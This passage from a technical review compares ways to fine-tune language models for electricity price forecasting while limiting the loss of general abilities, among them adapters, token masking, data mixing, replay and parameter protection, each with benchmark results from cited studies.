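CastFlow, the electricity system from the earlier sections, works this way. Grok 4 plans and checks the work with frozen parameters, so it cannot lose any abilities. Qwen3-4B is trained to write the forecasts and may still lose other abilities, so a developer would have to test it before reusing it as an assistant.

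The forecasts also depend on what the two models pass to each other. When Pan and colleagues removed all the tools, including the draft forecast, the error on hourly transformer temperatures rose from 8.00 to 23.71. But passing on more evidence does not always help, since removing the statistical summaries lowered the error on the French market from 708 to 676. Grok 4 checks a forecast against the tools' results without seeing the true values, so it can approve a forecast that agrees with misleading evidence.

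Using a separate specialist means running a second model. In a timing test that used a fixed plan instead of one from Grok 4, the system took 15 to 17 seconds to produce 24 prices and about 40 seconds to produce 96 values. The specialist can stay small, since an 8-billion-parameter version had higher errors than the 4-billion-parameter version on two datasets.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer resources. It freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of changes to add to them. The developer can apply the changes when a user wants a forecast and leave them out otherwise, which restores the original model exactly. This allows one copy of the model to handle both forecasting and general use, although its general abilities may still be weaker while it forecasts. *HyperRepair* (2026) uses a similar switch to repair a model after fine-tuning. It freezes the damaged model and adds a separate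 path that restores general ability. Turning the path off brings back the fine-tuned model's predictions.

### Limiting how far the model moves

A low learning rate is the easiest safeguard to try. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on short Python problems, then tested it on mathematics, science questions and database queries. At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, the model's scores on these other tasks fell by an average of 34.7% of their original values. At $10^{-7}$, they fell by 1.6%, and its programming score rose by 1.3%.

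Low learning rates can also limit what the model learns. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), the model learned less from three passes through the data at a low rate than from two at a higher one. Most of the forgetting appeared in tests that required the model to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution, while scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU stayed fairly stable. A developer who checked only multiple-choice scores could therefore miss most of the forgetting.

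LoRA protects general ability less reliably when its changes stay active. *Finetune Once* (2025) states that LoRA reduces forgetting but gives weaker results in unfamiliar domains. But when Wu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the Python problems, its scores on other tasks fell by 38% with LoRA and 32% with full fine-tuning. With DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, they fell by 8.5%. All three methods also made the model worse at programming, so the training recipe itself was poor.

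A KL penalty limits changes in the model's output instead of its weights. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) applies this idea to SFT with a method called Anchored Learning. On two 3-billion-parameter models, the method kept general scores close to the original and brought strong gains on the new task, though ordinary SFT brought the largest.

In reinforcement learning, such a penalty can weaken new learning almost as much as it reduces forgetting. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, trained models on text and visual puzzles, one kind after another. A penalty for moving away from the model's state before each new task added 5.4 points to the final average by reducing forgetting, but took away 5.0 by weakening what the model learned from each task. Restricting updates to directions that mattered less to earlier skills did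 worse, adding 2.7 points by reducing forgetting but taking away 7.9 by weakening learning.

### Training on text the model finds likely

The on-policy explanation suggests changing the SFT examples instead of restricting the updates. Wu and colleagues tested three ways to do this. In the first, the model wrote 32 answers to each problem and trained on correct ones. In the second, it rephrased the reference solutions in its own words. In the third, it trained on the original reference solutions with unlikely tokens masked, so those tokens stayed in its input but did not count toward the loss. The table shows relative changes in Llama's scores.

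| Training text | Other tasks | Programming | Preparation, in GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | −34.7% | −2.2% | None |
| The model's own correct answers | +3.1% | +1.6% | 16.8 hours |
| Rephrased reference solutions | −5.3% | −9.6% | 37 minutes |
| Reference solutions with unlikely tokens masked | −0.2% | +3.2% | 4.5 minutes |

The mask covered every token to which the original model gave a probability below 0.4, which was 20% to 24% of the text. On Gemma, masking a random quarter of the tokens instead cut the loss on other tasks from 38% to 9% but lowered the programming score by 16%. Masking the least likely tokens removed both losses.

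Smaller weight changes do not fully explain the mask's benefit. Wu and colleagues used dropout and weight decay instead of the mask to keep the weight changes roughly the same size. Llama's scores on other tasks still fell by 3.5% to 11%, depending on the settings, but rose by 1.9% with the mask.

Masking would be risky for the numbers in a forecast, because the unlikely tokens are often the ones the model most needs to learn. Suppose a price is equally likely to be 40 or 60, but the original model gives a probability of 0.3 to a first digit of 4 and 0.7 to a 6. The mask would hide the 4 in every example and leave the 6, so training would push the model toward always starting with 6. A developer could avoid this by applying the mask only to the reasoning and keeping every token of the final number.

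Training a model on the closest of its own forecasts has a different weakness. Some forecasts will be close only by luck, and the model will learn the reasoning behind those too.

### Mixing in general data

Another approach is to include general examples in the training data, so that the model keeps training on abilities it might lose. The main difficulty is deciding how many to include. *Finetune Once* points out that searching for a good ratio soon takes a lot of computation. Trying every whole-number ratio from one to five general examples per specialized example means processing 20 times as much text as the specialized dataset contains.

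RECAP adjusts the balance during training. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, mixed general data into RLVR and gave each objective $k$, such as correct answers or correct format, a weight proportional to $\exp(s_k/5)$, where

$$s_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the objective's recent average loss, $\tilde\mu_k$ is its average loss over the preceding period, and $\sigma_k$ measures how much the loss fluctuates. An objective gets more weight while its loss is falling or unstable, and less once the loss settles.

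Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, mainly on visual reasoning. LISA tests whether a model can mark the part of an image that a question refers to, MathVerse tests visual mathematics, and OCRBench tests reading text in images.

| Training | LISA | MathVerse | OCRBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 26.3 | 39.5 |
| Reasoning data only | 57.6 | 40.7 | 38.6 |
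| Equal mix of data sources | 65.2 | 36.1 | 38.1 |
| Equal mix with a KL penalty | 65.1 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 40.8 | 39.7 |

An equal mix prevented the loss on LISA but lost some of the gain in mathematics, while RECAP prevented the loss and kept the gain. It is not clear why the reweighting would make so much difference. Late in one run, the format reward had settled ($s_k$ of about 1) while accuracy still fluctuated ($s_k$ of about 1.3), which gives accuracy only 6% more weight. The results have no error ranges, so some of RECAP's lead over the equal mix may be due to chance.

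General ability was also fairly easy to protect in this experiment. Training on reasoning data alone raised scores on seven of the nine tests and lowered them only on LISA and OCRBench. The general data included practice at finding objects in images and reading text, which is close to what those two tests measure. The results are good evidence that practice preserves the skills it covers, but they provide little evidence about skills outside the mix.

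RECAP needs no extra model and almost no extra computation for the weights, but the developer has to collect general examples and find a way to score them.

### Returning to earlier prompts

*Beyond Forgetting* also compared training on one task at a time with joint training on all of them. The models trained on one task at a time reached 88% of the jointly trained models' scores. Later training lowered their scores on earlier tasks by only 2.5 points on average, so most of the shortfall came from weaker learning rather than forgetting.

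The researchers closed the gap by replacing some of each new task's prompts with prompts from earlier tasks that the model solved only some of the time. The final models reached 103% of the joint score on average, with no increase in the number of prompts or rollouts per update. The improvement came from better learning on each new task and more benefit from earlier ones, while retention got slightly worse.

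Replay helped only when the model generated new answers to the old prompts. On a sequence of ten text tasks, the final average was 49.9% without replay, 47.5% with stored answers from an earlier version of the model, and 63.3% with new answers. Joint training reached 65.3%. So a developer who adds a forecasting task to an existing model should save the old prompts and their checkers rather than the old answers. All of these tests used tasks from the training sequence, so they do not measure the effect on wider abilities.

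A model can also forget problems within a single training set. When all its rollouts for a problem are correct, GRPO learns nothing more from that problem, but updates from other problems can still make the model worse at it. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ReMind, which keeps a queue of mastered problems. Every five updates, problems from the queue fill a tenth of the batch for review. A problem leaves the queue if all the new rollouts are correct and goes to the back if any are wrong. In 21% of 1,275 reviews, at least one rollout was wrong.

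An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 64.1 on eight image-and-text benchmarks when trained with ReMind, and 60.3 when trained with ordinary GRPO. Three further runs all scored about 64.2. Reviews of earlier problems accounted for about 2% of the training prompts and 3% of the running time. Choosing those problems at random gave 62.9, so most of the gain came from seeing old problems again. Raising the share of reviews to 10% also reduced the gain, perhaps because the extra reviews displaced new problems.

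ReMind would need changes for forecasting because rollouts are rarely all correct. A developer could count a case as mastered when every rollout beats the draft forecast. But with repeated practice on the same week of prices, the model could learn patterns that occurred only by chance, and Qin and colleagues warn about overfitting to narrow training data. A safer use would be to put general prompts with definite answers in the queue, such as arithmetic or instructions that a program can check. These would use little of the training budget and produce a correction only when the model started to fail.

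### Training on several domains from the start

A developer can also build a broad training set from the start. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it). In a smaller experiment, they trained each model on either 3,000 problems from one domain or all six sets together.

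Training on problems from other domains improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, but helped much less in logic, tables and simulation. The researchers suggest this is because the base model's original training included less of the last three. The mixed set generally matched or beat the single-domain sets, though it contained six times as many problems.

Training on only harder problems did not protect other skills. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on only the harder mathematics problems scored 21.7% on AIME, compared with 15.8% after training on the unfiltered set. But it scored 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems. Nguyen and colleagues found that hard problems helped preserve coverage in mathematics, so the same choice of problems may protect one ability and harm another.

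Trained on the full dataset, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models beat the best rival's average on 17 tests by 7.9 and 6.7 points. The NeurIPS version of the study gives 7.3 and 7.8. Most rivals had trained only on mathematics, so they had less practice in the other domains. On instruction following, which was not in the training mix, the smaller model scored 35.8%, below a rival's 39.6%. The comparison has no scores for the base models, so it is better evidence of the value of broad practice than of whether the models forgot anything. Training each model took about three days on 160 GPUs, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours.

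### Protecting the parameters that changed most

*RL Forgets!* proposes a way to limit drift on prompts from old tasks without storing any old data. An ordinary KL penalty misses this drift. For small updates, the drift is roughly a weighted sum of the squared parameter changes, where each weight reflects how strongly that parameter affects the old behavior. Calculating the weights would require old prompts and extra computation.

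Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) uses a cheap substitute. It assumes that the parameters that moved most during a task are the ones that matter most to it. After each task, the program adds them to a protected set $S$. During the next task, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\left|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k\right|$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the parameter's current value, $\tilde\theta_k$ is its value at the end of the previous task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty uses the absolute change, it pulls the parameter back equally hard at any distance. A squared penalty hardly resists very small changes, so many of them can accumulate.

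Luo and colleagues tested CPO on the five visual tasks described earlier. With the 4-billion-parameter model, CPO reached a final accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO, the best of the other methods. CPO learned each task almost as well as GSPO, with accuracy right after each task of 69.7%, compared with 70.1%. Final accuracy was only 56.2% when randomly chosen parameters were protected, and 57.4% with a squared penalty.

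Training with CPO raised the average on the 11 outside benchmarks from 59.5% to 64.3%, whereas GSPO had lowered it. But CPO also cut accuracy on questions about everyday scenes from 68.2% to 49.4%, a larger drop than with GSPO, which cut it to 59.9%.

CPO adds little computation, but it has a serious limitation for someone who trains a forecaster only once. The protected set is empty during the first task, so the first round of training is ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't protect the abilities the model started with. CPO could be more useful for a forecaster that needs an update every few months, because it would protect what the model learned in earlier rounds.

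### Choosing safeguards for a forecaster

If a system needs only forecasts from the trained model, a separate specialist or a switchable adapter is the best choice. The original model stays intact even if training goes badly, and CastFlow has at least shown that this arrangement can forecast well. The other safeguards matter when the same model must forecast and do other work in one conversation, such as choosing tools or explaining a result.

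In that case, the evidence best supports mixing general prompts into RLVR and having the current model answer them. The prompts should cover the abilities users will need, since training seems to protect mainly the skills that are practiced. For the SFT stage, masking unlikely tokens in the reasoning takes little enough compute to try first. A developer can combine either method with a lower learning rate, but should check that the forecasts still improve.

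None of the evidence for the other safeguards comes from forecasting. Researchers tested RECAP and CPO only on models that read images, and token masking only on models trained in mathematics or programming. *Beyond Forgetting* tests its replay method only on puzzles, and ReMind's results come from images, video and mathematics. Cheng, Hao and colleagues included questions about financial tables, but those questions have known answers and don't require predicting future prices.

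A developer who mixes in general questions and has removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation also needs to keep the rewards on a similar scale. Otherwise, two price forecasts with squared errors of 100 and 400 would differ by 300 in reward, while a right and a wrong answer to a general question would differ by 1, so the general questions would have almost no influence on the update. Dividing the squared errors by a fixed typical value for each market would bring the two kinds of reward closer in size without changing which forecast is best.
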